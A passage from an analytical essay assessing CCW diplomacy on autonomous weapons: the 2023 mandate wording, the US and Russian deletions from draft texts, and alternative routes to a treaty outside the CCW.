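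A majority in the UN General Assembly could start its own treaty negotiations, as Russia's supporters did on cybercrime in 2019. Assembly members also used this route in 2017 to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 voted for it. No nuclear-armed state has joined.

Governments have also negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW. They concluded a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997, after CCW talks had produced rules that many states thought too weak, and one on cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks had produced no rules. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. More than 160 states still joined the mine ban, although several countries near Russia have withdrawn since 2025.

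### Whether the formula helped

Türkiye's statement is the best evidence that the 2023 formula kept the talks going. Its delegate said the country could join the consensus in September on the understanding that the elements were "without prejudice to the nature of any possible future instrument", and called the qualifiers that confirmed this essential. Russia and the United States were less explicit, but they had opposed a binding text for years and would hardly have agreed to start writing one in 2023. Without the formula there would probably have been no common definition and no list of prohibited uses.

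Support for negotiations also grew while the group worked, from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose diplomat Julien Thöni presided over the November conference, called the new mandate "a significant step forward". It is one on paper, because the group must now produce an instrument instead of elements of one.

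Critics reply that the same formula let opponents of a treaty shape its contents without committing to making it binding. In September the United States and Russia cut protections from a text that treaty supporters hoped would become law, and in November they refused to say that it would. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

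Delay also makes strict rules harder to agree on, a problem that would not arise in a dispute about definitions. Each year of talks gives more armies a stake in systems that a treaty might prohibit. Reuters reported in March 2026, in an article carried by ThePrint, that armies had used AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

Both sides accept that consensus on a treaty was impossible in 2023 and again in 2026, but they disagree about what treaty supporters should have done instead. The formula did little harm if a treaty is worth having only with the main military powers, because those powers were not going to sign anyway. But if a treaty without them would still change how weapons are made and sold, as the mine ban did for many years, then the formula kept about a hundred governments occupied in a forum where they could not win. The second view looks somewhat stronger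 after November, since three years of accommodation did not change the Russian or American position on legal force. However, nobody knows how many of the 98 states would join a treaty that their larger allies rejected, and some of those allies, such as Britain, France and Germany, are cautious.

### A floor for the principles and a ceiling on legal force

The 2019 principles set a minimum for later texts. Their main sentences survived into the December 2025 draft, and none of the deletions reported from September 2026 affected them. They were easy to keep because most of them repeat law that already bound the states concerned. They also did not stop the group from going further, since the draft contains prohibitions and calls for human control over the use and effects of the weapons themselves, neither of which was in the 2019 list.

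The stronger wording on human control had no comparable protection. The ban in the November 2024 draft became a recommendation within about a year, because its supporters could not hold the other parties to a provisional draft. Since September 2026, the surviving references to judgement and control have been in a report that every party accepted, so a government that wants to remove them in 2027 will have to explain why.

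The 2023 mandate meets the test for a ceiling on legal force better than any other wording on AI. Governments made public proposals for a protocol, but the conference adopted a mandate that still leaves the nature of the instrument undecided. During this process, the old wording was offered as the alternative to "negotiate".

Russia and the United States objected to binding rules before the 2023 mandate existed, and the consensus rule would have let them block a protocol even without the phrase "without prejudging its nature", so the wording was probably not the main obstacle to one. The phrase did make it easier for them to refuse, because they could defend the status quo instead of rejecting a treaty outright.

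The September cuts may set a second limit on what later texts can require. States that want to restore "predictable", "reliable" or the review of targets must now propose them as additions to an agreed text, and the two governments that removed them must consent to each one.
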